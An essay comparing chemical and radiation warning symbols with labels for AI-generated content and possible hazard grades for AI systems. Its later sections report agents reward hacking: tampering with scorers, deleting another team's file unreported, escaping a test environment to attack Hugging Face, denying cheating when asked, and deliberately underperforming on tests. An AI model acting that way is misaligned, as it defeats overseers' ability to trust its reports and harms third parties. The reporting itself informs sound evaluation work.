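C2PA, the industry body behind Content Credentials, introduced a visible mark for them in 2023. The mark is the lower-case letters "cr" in a rounded outline. On websites that support it, people can select the mark to see the file's history.

The "cr" mark means that a provenance record is available, not that AI made the content. Even a news photograph straight from a camera can have such a record, so somebody who took the mark for an AI warning could end up distrusting the pictures whose origin is easiest to check. In the first draft of the Code, the EU's experts included Adobe's version of the mark among their samples, as a model for an icon that people could open to learn what AI had changed. The task force under the final Code is to explore such an interactive layer.

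The underlying metadata is closer to a common standard than any visible label. Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes how OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been turning Content Credentials into an international standard, numbered 22144. It also supports a forum on standards for AI and media authenticity, together with the International Telecommunication Union and the International Electrotechnical Commission. This work mainly concerns how software records and checks a file's origin, and creating a common picture for the public is a separate task.

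The table sets out the main requirements. The EU row combines the law with the voluntary Code.

| Rules | In force | What people see or hear | Size, position and duration | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2026; file marks from older systems by 2 December 2026 | "AI", optionally with "generated" or "modified"; spoken notice for audio | No fixed size; on the content from first exposure, repeated after breaks in a video | Signed metadata and a watermark for most content |
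| China | 1 September 2025 | "AI" or the Chinese term, plus "generated" or "synthesized"; speech or Morse rhythm for audio | Characters at least 5% of the shortest side; edge or corner; two seconds at the start of a video | Metadata required |
| California | 2 August 2026 | A label that providers must offer and users may decline | Clear and conspicuous; no fixed size | Provider, system, version, time and identifier |
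| South Korea | 22 January 2026; enforcement after a one-year grace period | Notice of AI use, clearly recognizable on realistic content | No fixed size | Accepted in place of a visible mark on less realistic content |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Prominent label; notice at the start of audio | No fixed size, after a 10% proposal failed | Permanent metadata where feasible |
| Content Credentials | Voluntary, since 2023 | "cr", which opens the file's history | Depends on the website or app | Signed metadata |

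### How far this resembles the chemical process

No common symbol exists yet, but the letters "AI" come closest. They are the main element of the EU's label and an accepted part of China's, and a producer could probably satisfy both design rules with "AI" in large capitals followed by the Chinese characters for "generated". Two of the largest markets would then share a recognizable mark without a treaty. However, people would still have to know what the English abbreviation stands for, while they can recognize a flame without knowing English.

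The lack of a common trigger for labelling is a bigger obstacle, because AI rules have no equivalent of the GHS's building blocks. A video from a generator with 200,000 monthly users falls outside California's law but can fall under the EU's. The hobbyist's unlabelled video, which is lawful in Europe, could oblige a platform in India to add a label. If other governments copied the EU icon but kept their own triggers, people would see the same mark in more places, but its absence would mean something different in each.

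The EU has a standing body of sorts. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, the same interval as for the GHS. Meanwhile, the task force can update the icon and develop a version for audio, but participation in it is voluntary and it has no authority outside the EU. C2PA works across borders, but it is an industry body and can't oblige a government to adopt its mark.

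The two processes also differed in who decided the final design. Government experts settled the chemical symbols among themselves. In the EU, six independent experts wrote the text, everyone else commented, and the Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the result was adequate. This took about ten months from the call for participants, with a legal deadline approaching. The EU tested its icons on members of the public before releasing them, which the chemical negotiators had not done for the torso with a star. But the EU was designing for 27 countries that already shared a law, while the chemical negotiators started without one.

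## When does a chemical, an AI output or an AI system need a label?

A chemical's hazard pictogram follows from its classification, not from the supplier's choice. The supplier collects test results or other evidence, compares this evidence with the criteria for each type of hazard, and assigns a category for every type that applies. The category determines the symbol, the signal word and the hazard statement.

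The acute toxicity estimate summarizes the evidence on poisoning by mouth as a single number, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower number means a stronger poison.

| Estimate (mg/kg) | Category | Symbol | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| Above 5, up to 50 | 2 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
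| Above 50, up to 300 | 3 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| Above 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | 5 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Categories 1 and 2 have identical labels, so the line between them at 5 mg/kg makes no difference to someone reading a bottle. It matters to shippers, because the strongest poisons need stronger packaging. Category 5 is one of the blocks that a regulator may leave out, and both the EU and OSHA have. A substance with an estimate of 3,000 mg/kg therefore gets no warning about swallowing in Germany, though it would get one in a country that uses all five categories.

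### A worked example

A substance with an estimate of 200 might also irritate the skin. Its toxicity puts it in category 3, which carries a skull, "Danger" and "Toxic if swallowed". Skin irritation carries an exclamation mark, "Warning" and "Causes skin irritation". Together, these would put two pictograms and two signal words on the label.

The precedence rules in paragraph 1.4.10.5.3 of the GHS limit which pictograms and signal words can appear together. If the skull and crossbones applies, the exclamation mark should not appear, and if "Danger" applies, "Warning" should not appear. The label still carries both hazard statements, so the reader learns about the skin irritation only from the words.

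OSHA's narrower rule keeps the exclamation mark for skin irritation even when the label has a skull, so an American workplace label for the same bottle would show both pictograms.

Most products are mixtures. If nobody has tested the mixture itself, the supplier can often estimate its toxicity from the ingredients:

$$\frac{100}{\text{ATE}_{\text{mix}}} = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{\text{ATE}_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the percentage of each toxic ingredient and $\text{ATE}_i$ is that ingredient's estimate. Suppose the substance makes up 20% of a cleaner and the rest is water. The right-hand side is 20/200, or 0.1, so the estimate for the cleaner is 1,000. That puts it in category 4, and the label changes from a skull with "Danger" to an exclamation mark with "Warning". At 5%, the estimate would be 4,000 and the label would have no symbol for poisoning.

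The cut-offs are partly arbitrary. A substance at 299 mg/kg is hardly more dangerous than one at 301, but the negotiators had to set a boundary somewhere. Two suppliers with the same data should still arrive at the same category. The standard OECD tests use fixed doses of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg, which match the cut-offs.

### What makes a picture a deepfake?

The EU uses a legal definition to decide which AI content needs a visible label, and somebody has to interpret it for each picture because AI content has no equivalent of a lethal dose. PPC Land notes that Article 50 requires a visible label in fewer cases than it requires a machine-readable mark in the file. For pictures, sound and video, only deepfakes need the visible label. The European Commission explained what counts as a deepfake in guidelines published on 20 July 2026, less than a fortnight before the duty took effect, as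 William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) points out.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) turns these guidelines into a procedure for judging social media posts. The first step is to check whether someone generated the content or altered it beyond standard editing. Standard edits include cropping, colour adjustment, compression, rescaling and small technical corrections. An edit goes beyond these if it inserts, removes or replaces objects, modifies a face, or otherwise changes the picture's meaning.

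Content that goes beyond standard editing is a deepfake only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- **Subject:** it shows persons, objects, places, entities or events. Objects include buildings and consumer goods.
- **Existence:** the subject exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. Dragons generally don't qualify.
- **Resemblance:** the content is highly similar to its subject, though it needn't be identical. A photorealistic style makes this likely.
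- **False appearance:** a person would wrongly take the content to be authentic, meaning where it came from or how someone made it, or truthful, meaning what it shows.

The creator's intention makes no difference to whether a deepfake needs a label. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, noted when the guidelines were still a draft that even an honest deployer would have to label one. But context does affect what counts as a deepfake, so a generated explosion in a film probably isn't one, because film audiences expect special effects. The deployer also has to consider the range of people likely to see the content, not only an average viewer.

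A chemical needs a label if it meets the criteria for any one hazard, and further hazards add to the label. But a picture needs a deepfake label only if it meets all four criteria, and the label is the same however convincing the picture is.

Three images show how the test works.

The first is a news photograph whose colours an editor has corrected with AI. It needs no label, because colour adjustment is a standard edit, and the four criteria do not apply to standard edits. A change that made clear water below a factory look brown would presumably not count as a standard edit, because it would alter what the photograph shows.

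Next, an estate agent uses AI to furnish a photograph of an empty flat. Adding a sofa is more than a standard edit. A sofa is an object, it could plausibly exist, and the picture looks like a photograph. Many viewers would believe the furniture was in the room when the picture was taken, so the image probably meets the last criterion too and needs a label. The agent's argument that people expect staging in property advertisements would be weak if some likely viewers don't know that AI can furnish a room.

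The last image is an entirely generated photograph of a riot that never happened, which a news site publishes as real. It meets all four criteria. A riot is a plausible event, and the picture doesn't have to show a real person or street. The publisher has the same basic duty as the estate agent, although its image could do far more damage.

If somebody made the riot picture with a video game instead of AI, Article 50 would not apply. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, describes much the same kind of content, however it was made. It lists prominent markings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks but does not directly require them.

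It's harder to apply these criteria consistently than to read a lethal dose off a table. Rijsbosch and two co-authors, all with experience of AI content, classified 500 posts. They had to revise their instructions several times because the guidelines were often not concrete enough for the variety of posts they found. They then coded 450 of the posts in pairs, with agreement on the main questions ranging from 79% to 98%. Their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement and equal 1 when agreement is perfect, were between 0.59 and 0.69. That is respectable for this kind of research, but it means that careful people will sometimes disagree about whether the law requires a label.

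Platforms have simpler triggers, mostly based on realism, but these also differ between platforms. In early August 2026, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Instagram required users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but not still images. TikTok's rule covered realistic-looking scenes and people in general, and X had no explicit labelling requirement for users. Someone posting the riot picture would have had to label it on TikTok but not on Instagram or X.

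### Should a label report the process or the harm?

The deepfake definition requires that AI made or changed the content, which is a fact about process, and that the content looks real but isn't, which is a stand-in for harm. A label could focus on process and tell people that AI was involved, or focus on harm and tell them that the content may mislead. Rijsbosch and colleagues trace research on this choice to papers by Epstein and co-authors in 2023 and Wittenberg and co-authors in 2024.

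The best argument for process labels is that nobody has to judge whether the content is true. A generator writes a signal into the file, the platform's software detects it, and the label appears under the same rule for a governing party and its opponents. A platform can do this for billions of posts, but it couldn't fact-check them all, and many people wouldn't want it to try. Process labels also help people who aren't worried about deception, such as a buyer who prefers hand-drawn illustrations.

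Supporters of harm labels can reply that AI is neither necessary nor sufficient to mislead people. A genuine photograph of an old riot, falsely dated yesterday, can mislead people as badly as a generated one, and only a harm label covers both. Holiday pictures retouched with AI would not need a harm label, which reduces the risk of over-warning. A harm label is also closer to the skull and crossbones, which warns of toxicity.

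The drawback is that harm depends on the caption, the date and the audience, so the same picture might need a warning in one post and not in another. Somebody has to judge this while the post is spreading, and a mistaken label amounts to a false accusation against the person who posted it.

Platforms often take stronger measures than labelling against synthetic content they find harmful. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that removals and demotions made up 99.97% of the moderation decisions that Instagram tagged as synthetic media and reported to an EU database between January 2025 and September 2026. The database has no filter for labelling decisions, so this figure doesn't show how often Instagram labels such content. But it suggests that a "may mislead" label would apply mainly to posts that are too misleading to leave alone but not bad enough to remove.

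A process label can be applied too broadly, as Meta's "Made with AI" label was in 2024. Meta attached it to content that users had declared as made with AI and to images whose files contained standard signals of AI use. Photo-editing software could write such a signal even if the photographer had used an AI tool only to remove a small blemish, and photographers found the label on their own pictures. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his photograph of a basketball game from about forty years earlier and suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had caused it.

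The signal correctly identified the software, but the words "Made with AI" implied that no camera was involved. In July Meta changed the label to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu on the post for content only edited with AI, but kept it in plain view on content generated entirely by AI. In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram and YouTube still put some AI labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

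Meta's trigger for labelling had no cut-off, because its signals recorded that a tool had been used but not how much it had changed the content. Chemical rules have concentration limits, below which an ingredient usually doesn't affect the classification. The EU's exclusion of standard edits is a similar cut-off, expressed in words instead of percentages. Meta's later distinction between edited and fully generated content is cruder, because a face swap is an edit but can do more harm than a fully generated landscape.

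Meta's 2024 policy also allowed a more prominent label on content with a particularly high risk of seriously deceiving the public about something important. Using both kinds of label seems better than using either alone, because software can apply the process label widely while people decide which few posts need the stronger label because a mistake by viewers would be serious. The two labels resemble "Warning" and "Danger", except that the stronger one depends on judgement rather than measurement.

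### Could an AI system carry a graded hazard label?

A label on a whole AI system would be closer to a chemical label, because testers can measure some harmful tendencies before customers use the system. In 2020 a group led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Foundation designed an ethics label for AI systems. It looked like the energy label on a European fridge and graded systems from A to G on six values, including privacy and transparency. Singapore's government announced in 2024 that it wanted safety labels for generative AI apps, similar to those on medicines. The EU's AI Act will require a CE mark on high-risk systems, but the mark has no grades and indicates only that the provider declares that the system complies with the law.

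A more recent proposal grades attacks instead of products. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The scale rates each jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It follows the example of the system that security teams use to score software flaws.

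A hazard label would also need a standard test that produces comparable numbers for different products. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is a possible starting point. It has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, from chemical weapons to bias. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

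The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, which is wide enough to try sorting the models into categories. The cut-offs in this table are invented for that purpose. The figures come from Gray Swan and from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Cheating rate | Trial label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | None | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) |
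| 2% to below 10% | "Warning", no symbol | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (both 4.1%), Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) |
| 10% to below 40% | "Warning" and an exclamation mark | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (14.1%), Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) |
| 40% or more | "Danger" and a stronger symbol | xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) |

A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised would surely want to know whether it was in the top or bottom row. Placement in the middle is less reliable. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the model might belong in the row above. More runs or broader categories would make placement more reliable.

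A bigger problem is that the rate combines acts of very different severity. In one scenario, Gray Swan's testers asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both are reward hacking, but a model that cheats rarely and breaks into other companies when it does could be worse than one that often takes trivial shortcuts. Two substances are much easier to compare by lethal dose, because it measures only one outcome, death.

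### One grade or several?

A single grade for each model would be misleading, because models that do badly on one hazard can do well on another. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, covers both cheating and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results on cheating, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in Gray Swan's prompt injection results. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for Carbon, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which did worst.

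Chemical labels give each type of hazard its own categories, and AI labels could do the same. Each signal word would then have to indicate roughly the same severity across hazards. The ILO working group wanted this consistency for chemicals but had trouble comparing how severe cancer and flammability are. It would be at least as hard to say what rate of cheating is as bad as a given rate of help with biological weapons.

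The number of attempts matters too, much as the dose does for a poison. Gray Swan found a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which for 15 attempts is about 19%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and some methods resemble others. Even so, the calculation shows that a cut-off of, say, 5% means little unless the rule also fixes the number of attempts.

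### Would the category stay the same?

Toxicity estimates can vary with the species or method used, but results for AI agents vary much more with the choice of test. They also depend on how thorough the testers are. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, so testers who relied on an agent's own account would underestimate the rate of cheating.

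*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that an earlier United States government audit found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one set of cybersecurity challenges. Kouremetis's own study of 22 models found it in 37.1% of the runs that passed. These percentages have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable, which is a problem for anyone who wants a common scale.

The same study tested whether instructions could stop the cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure. The overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. On the trial scale above, the same fall in a single model would move it into a milder category, though only its instructions had changed.

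Other agents can have a similar effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agent tested alone might therefore get a mild label and then behave much worse in a team.

Chemical labels depend on separating hazard from exposure. That separation is weaker for AI agents, because where an agent is used can change its tendency to do harm as well as the number of people it could affect. For example, a chatbot without access to files can't delete any, however often it cheats when used as an agent.

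The rules for chemical mixtures suggest a partial solution. A supplier of a cleaning product classifies the whole mixture, not just its most toxic ingredient. An AI label could likewise apply to a finished product, including its model, instructions, tools and safeguards, instead of to the model alone. There is no formula for calculating the product's hazards from those parts, so somebody would have to test each product. That would be expensive for a company that sells hundreds of them, and customers could still change the instructions afterwards.

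Labels would also go out of date quickly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September 2026, was Google's third Flash model in six weeks (Plumb, *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, 2026). A product's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of how models respond to biology questions. Most results were flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This change made the model more useful and not necessarily more hazardous, but it shows that a label would need a test date as well as a version number, and probably regular retesting.

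### The system card as a safety data sheet

A graded label would have room for only a few results, so buyers would also need a longer document. Developers already publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what safeguards they added. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, access for trusted users and outside testing. It also assesses the risk of misuse for weapons and cyberattacks.

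The documentation that developers publish about their AI models serves a similar purpose to a chemical's safety data sheet, but it has no standard format. Data sheets have the same sixteen headings in the same order, so a firefighter can turn to section 5 of any of them for advice on putting out a fire. AI developers choose their own headings and many of their own tests, so a buyer comparing two models may find that their developers measured different things, or measured the same thing under different conditions.

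Chemical suppliers usually classify their own products and write their own data sheets, so it may be acceptable for an AI developer to write the document. But suppliers can use published test methods, which another laboratory can repeat. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A compulsory label based on its scores would therefore need some independent check on Gray Swan.

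Google's report also has the heading "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", which has no counterpart in a chemical data sheet. It covers the possibility that a model recognizes a test and does worse on purpose, which could make it look less capable of harm than it is. Chemical testers have to worry about contamination, faulty equipment and the choice of animal, but not about a substance behaving differently because it is being tested.

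## Should a symbol explain itself or be taught?

A warning symbol can show something that people should understand without help, such as a flame for a flammable liquid, or it can be a mark with no obvious meaning that people have to learn. Radiation and viruses are hard to draw because nobody can see them. The International Institute for Information Design's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* warns that symbols for radiation and biohazards are very unlikely to reach the usual pass mark with the general public. Designers have tried both approaches for these hazards.

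### The radiation trefoil

The trefoil is the three-bladed radiation symbol, usually black on yellow. A small group at the University of California Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley "doodled" it in 1946, according to *Radiation Warning Symbol (Trefoil)*, a short history from Oak Ridge Associated Universities. Nels Garden, who headed the laboratory's health chemistry group, later wrote that it was supposed to represent activity radiating from an atom.

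In his letters about the colours, Garden was mostly concerned with making the sign distinctive. He chose magenta partly because he expected its high price to stop people from using it "promiscuously" for other things. He put it on a blue background because there was little blue in the areas where people worked with radioactive material, and he disliked yellow because it was so common. In a 1949 letter quoted in ORAU's *Original Trefoil Warning Sign from Berkeley (ca. 1947)*, Garden reported that blue itself had come to indicate radioactivity at Berkeley, even on the lid of a waste can or a patch of floor. A visitor from another laboratory would not have known what the blue meant.

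Most workers thought blue was a poor choice, since it faded outdoors and wasn't supposed to appear on warning signs. In early 1948, staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory stapled magenta trefoils to cards of different colours, and a committee viewed them outdoors from 20 feet away and chose yellow. The committee was comparing visibility, and there is no evidence that it asked anyone what the signs meant. It had little reason to ask. IAEA's *How Are Universal Ionizing Radiation Symbols Used Around the World?* explains that the trefoil was for laboratories and other controlled places, where people with access to radioactive material would already know it.

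Hospitals and factories later began using radioactive material too, and some of their old equipment ended up with people who had no training.

### The accident in Samut Prakarn

A hospital in Bangkok treated cancer patients with a machine containing cobalt-60, a strongly radioactive metal. When the hospital replaced the machine in the 1990s, it had no room to store the old one and sold it to a local equipment supplier that had no licence for it. In 1999 the supplier moved the machine to an empty car park with gaps in the fence. IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002) describes the accident that followed.

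In late January 2000, scrap collectors obtained part of the machine, which they claimed to have bought. The part had a trefoil and a written warning, but they didn't know what the symbol meant and couldn't read the language. On 1 February, two men worked on the lead and steel cylinder inside for about an hour with a hammer and chisel. Two of the group then took it to a junkyard in Samut Prakarn, one of them riding with his leg over it. A junkyard worker cut it open with a torch, and the radioactive source, a piece of metal about 4 centimetres long, fell out unnoticed.

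Several of the men soon had headaches and nausea. On 12 February the junkyard's owner, who had begun to suspect the metal, asked another collector to throw away two small pieces, which turned out not to be radioactive. Doctors alerted the authorities on 18 February, and an emergency team recovered the source from the scrap heap early on 20 February. Ten people had received high doses, and three junkyard workers died within two months.

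The label was only one of the causes. The fence needed repair, the hospital reportedly hadn't told the regulator about the sale, and Thailand had just eight inspectors for all its users of radiation sources. But once the other protections had failed, the men had only the label to warn them, and the IAEA concluded that the trefoil had not conveyed the hazard. It called for a review of whether the most dangerous sources needed a sign that people could understand intuitively. Time (2007) reported that accidental exposure to radioactive sources had killed at least 20 people and injured more than 400 over two decades, and that experts thought the true toll was much higher.

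The IAEA Bulletin (2007) reported a later survey in which only 6% of respondents in India, Brazil and Kenya recognized the trefoil. Public interest in radiation does not guarantee that people understand its symbols either. A decade after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, *Investigation of Radiation Safety Pictogram Recognition in Daily Life* (Choi and Choi, 2021) found that 63.3% of South Korean respondents could not correctly identify six radiation safety pictograms.

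When the IAEA showed the trefoil to schoolchildren, many took it for something harmless, such as a propeller. This may be worse than having no idea what it means, because a propeller is a believable thing to find on machinery, and someone who sees the symbol that way has no reason to ask about it.

### The biohazard symbol

In the 1960s, American laboratories had no common sign for dangerous biological material. According to *The Biohazard Warning Symbol* (Shea, 2025), the Navy used a pink rectangle, the Army an inverted blue triangle, and the postal service a white staff and snake on violet. The National Cancer Institute, which was investigating whether viruses cause cancer, hired Dow Chemical to study the risks in laboratories. Charles Baldwin, an environmental health engineer who led Dow's team, toured laboratories around the country and found a range of serious accidents that were probably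 preventable. His team concluded that the lack of a common symbol endangered the public.

Baldwin wanted a symbol that was "memorable and meaningless". He drew up six criteria with Robert Runkle of the cancer institute and Dow's package designers. The symbol had to be striking, unique and unambiguous, and easy to recognize and recall. It also had to be easy to stencil, look the same from every side, and be acceptable to people of various ethnic backgrounds, but the criteria did not require that people understand it without being taught.

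Dow Chemical Company's artists produced more than 40 designs, and the team selected six for testing. The company's marketing department wrote up the work in *A Study of the Meaningfulness and Memorability of Various Symbols* (March 1966). The 300 participants came from groups that Dow used to test product labels. They saw the six candidates mixed with 18 familiar designs, including a dollar sign, an ampersand and the Chevrolet logo, and guessed what each one meant. The design now in use attracted the fewest guesses.

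A week later, the same people saw 60 symbols, 24 of them from the first session, and picked out those they remembered. Two designs scored highest for memorability, and the team chose the one that had also attracted the fewest guesses.

The winning symbol would have come last in an ordinary comprehension test. Baldwin counted the lack of guesses as a success because any meaning people already attach to a symbol competes with the one they need to learn. If many people see a flower, a trainer first has to correct them, and anyone who misses the training will go on seeing a flower. People with no idea what a symbol means can at least tell that they need to ask. Hibiscus Plc, a label supplier, quotes Baldwin as saying that he wanted no prior meaning "so we could educate people as to what it means".

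The tests showed that people remembered the symbol's shape for a week, but not that they would remember its meaning after someone explained it, or that an untrained person would stay away from a door marked with it. This mattered less for the symbol's first users, because laboratories can train their staff.

Baldwin and Runkle presented the biohazard symbol in *Science* in 1967. The Centers for Disease Control and OSHA adopted it, the American National Standards Institute made it a standard in 1969, and ISO followed in 1986. Shea considers its effect on safety great but hard to quantify.

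Some evidence suggests that the teaching works. *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols*, a four-country survey about the symbols on malaria test kits, found that participants in Cuba, who had recently attended biosafety training, did best on the biohazard symbol. They may have differed from the other participants in other ways, but the training is the most likely explanation.

The same survey found that people generally understood pictures better than abstract marks, and most recognized an umbrella as "keep dry". But people can misread even a simple sign. The kits used a crossed-out 2 for "do not reuse", and several participants thought it meant that children under two should not have the product.

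The biohazard symbol was also easy to borrow because it was meaningless. It now appears on album covers, zombie films, tattoos, baby clothes and dog clothes. Shea first knew it as the emblem of a Brooklyn band called Biohazard, and when he saw it on stickers in his doctor's office as a teenager, he assumed the doctor was a fan. Baldwin was proud that so many people recognized the symbol, but not of all its uses. When the organizer of a biohazard seminar gave participants neckties covered in it, Baldwin sent him what he called "kind of a nasty letter".

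Garden had tried to prevent this sort of thing with expensive paint, but that doesn't stop people from printing the symbol on T-shirts. The damage may be small, because people can tell a T-shirt from a laboratory door. Shea doubts that many people would willingly walk into a room marked with the symbol. Still, people who know it only from T-shirts have learned that it looks menacing but not that it warns of infection.

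### The supplementary radiation symbol

In December 2000, ten months after the accident in Thailand, radiation regulators from many countries met in Buenos Aires. According to the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice *Ionizing Radiation Warning Symbol* (2007), they concluded that the trefoil had no inherent meaning for people without training and recommended an additional label for large radioactive sources. The label had to show anyone in the world, without words, that the object was dangerous and that they should leave it alone and run away.

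The IAEA's member states approved the project in 2001. A team that included graphic artists, sociologists and radiation specialists produced 50 designs and showed them to pupils at an international school in Vienna to find out which ones the children would intuitively interpret as "danger" or "bad". The children came from more than 80 countries, and many of them couldn't read yet. They took a yellow background to mean "caution" but not "danger", and the final symbol is red.

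The team cut the designs to five, and the member states checked these for unwelcome religious, cultural or historical associations. In 2005 the IAEA had the polling company Gallup test the five on 1,650 people in eleven countries, including Kenya, India, Poland and the United States. Interviewers asked people of different ages and levels of education, in towns and villages, how they reacted to each design and what they would do if they saw it.

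Respondents saw at once that the designs warned of something bad, but they could not tell what. Carolyn MacKenzie, the IAEA specialist who followed the tests, recalled that many people thought of AIDS, electricity, poison or traffic. The skull and crossbones was the only element they understood to mean a danger of death.

Baldwin would have rejected designs that attracted so many wrong guesses. The IAEA could accept some wrong guesses, because it needed people to leave the object alone, whether or not they could name the hazard. Someone who thinks a metal cylinder is full of poison will probably leave it shut. Other mistakes are more serious. Someone who thinks the warning is about electricity, for example, might assume the machine is safe once it is unplugged.

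This is also why the message became "stay away" instead of "radiation". A picture can remind people of radiation only if they already know what it is, and many of the people most at risk did not. MacKenzie said in IAEA's *New Symbol Launched to Warn Public About Radiation Dangers* that "we can't teach the world about radiation," but that the agency could warn people about dangerous sources for the price of a sticker.

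The winning design is a red triangle containing a trefoil with rays, a skull and crossbones, and a person running away. According to the IAEA Bulletin, this combination was the best at producing the right reaction, and results differed little by country, sex, age or education. The Bulletin gives no percentages for the winner, so it is hard to tell how many people still misread it.

The skull's meaning is partly learned too. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* reports that only 22.5% of workers in a Turkish study knew that a sign with a skull meant toxic material, while 73.2% thought it meant "danger of death". The researchers suggest this was because Turkish electrical panels used to have a skull with those words next to it. This is a poor result for a poison label, but "danger of death" would be close enough on a radioactive source.

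### Why the symbol is under the cover

The new symbol is for sources that can kill or seriously injure people, such as those in cancer treatment machines and food irradiators. ISO's *Ionizing-radiation warning* (2007), the standard that defines it, recommends placing it on the shield around the source and under the device's cover where practical, so people see it only if they try to take the machine apart. The standard forbids it on transport packages, vehicles and the doors of buildings, and the ordinary trefoil stays in use.

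Many companies feared the symbol would alarm people and turn them against everything radioactive, which was one reason for hiding it. MacKenzie overcame much of this resistance by explaining that the symbol would appear only on large, potentially dangerous sources. A skull on the outside of a cancer treatment machine would also frighten patients. People who see the symbol under the cover are about to do something dangerous but can still stop. The men in Thailand spent an hour chiselling at the shielding, so they would probably have seen it, though nobody can know whether they would have stopped.

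Without this explanation, the symbol can look excessive. Arms Control Wonk's *"New" Radiation Symbol* (2011) joked that its message was that everyone was going to die, then acknowledged in an update that a reader had explained it. The blogger follows nuclear matters professionally but did not notice the symbol until years after its launch.

There seems to be no public count of the devices that carry the symbol, and no study of whether it has prevented an accident. Seventeen countries voted for the standard, two opposed it and two abstained. Most manufacturers of radioactive sources agreed to put the symbol on new large ones, according to the NRC. But the commission didn't require American licensees to use it as of October 2012, when it last updated its fact sheet (NRC, 2007). Russia, the Netherlands and Britain have published ISO's standard as a national one, but that doesn't by itself oblige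 companies there to follow it. ISO confirmed the standard in 2021 and began another periodic review in January 2026.

Old machines are harder to label than new ones. The machine in Thailand dated from 1969 and its source from 1981, so an agreement covering only new sources would not have protected the scrap collectors. In 2007 the IAEA was still working out how to add the symbol to existing equipment.

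### What AI marks expect people to know

Viewers have to know what follows from the letters "AI", the main element of the EU's icons, even though the letters look self-explanatory to anyone who follows the news. Like the word "radiation", they name only a cause. Someone who thinks of AI as a program that answers questions might not realize that the letters in the corner of a video mean the scene never took place. Nobody is specifically responsible for teaching this. People pick it up from news reports, friends and their own use of AI, and those who use AI least are likely to learn it last.

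Plain words would sometimes work better than a symbol. The invented riot photograph discussed earlier could be labelled "This event did not happen", which readers can understand without knowing anything about AI. A publisher that generated the picture would know the sentence was true. An estate agent could label a photograph "Furniture added by computer". But such notices need translating, and somebody has to choose the right one for each picture.

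The sparkle icon would probably have failed Baldwin's first test, because people already know it from buttons for writing an email or touching up a photograph. A viewer who sees it beside a photograph may well take it for an editing tool and tap it. To use it as a disclosure, companies would have to teach people a second meaning while still using the icon for editing and writing tools in their own products.

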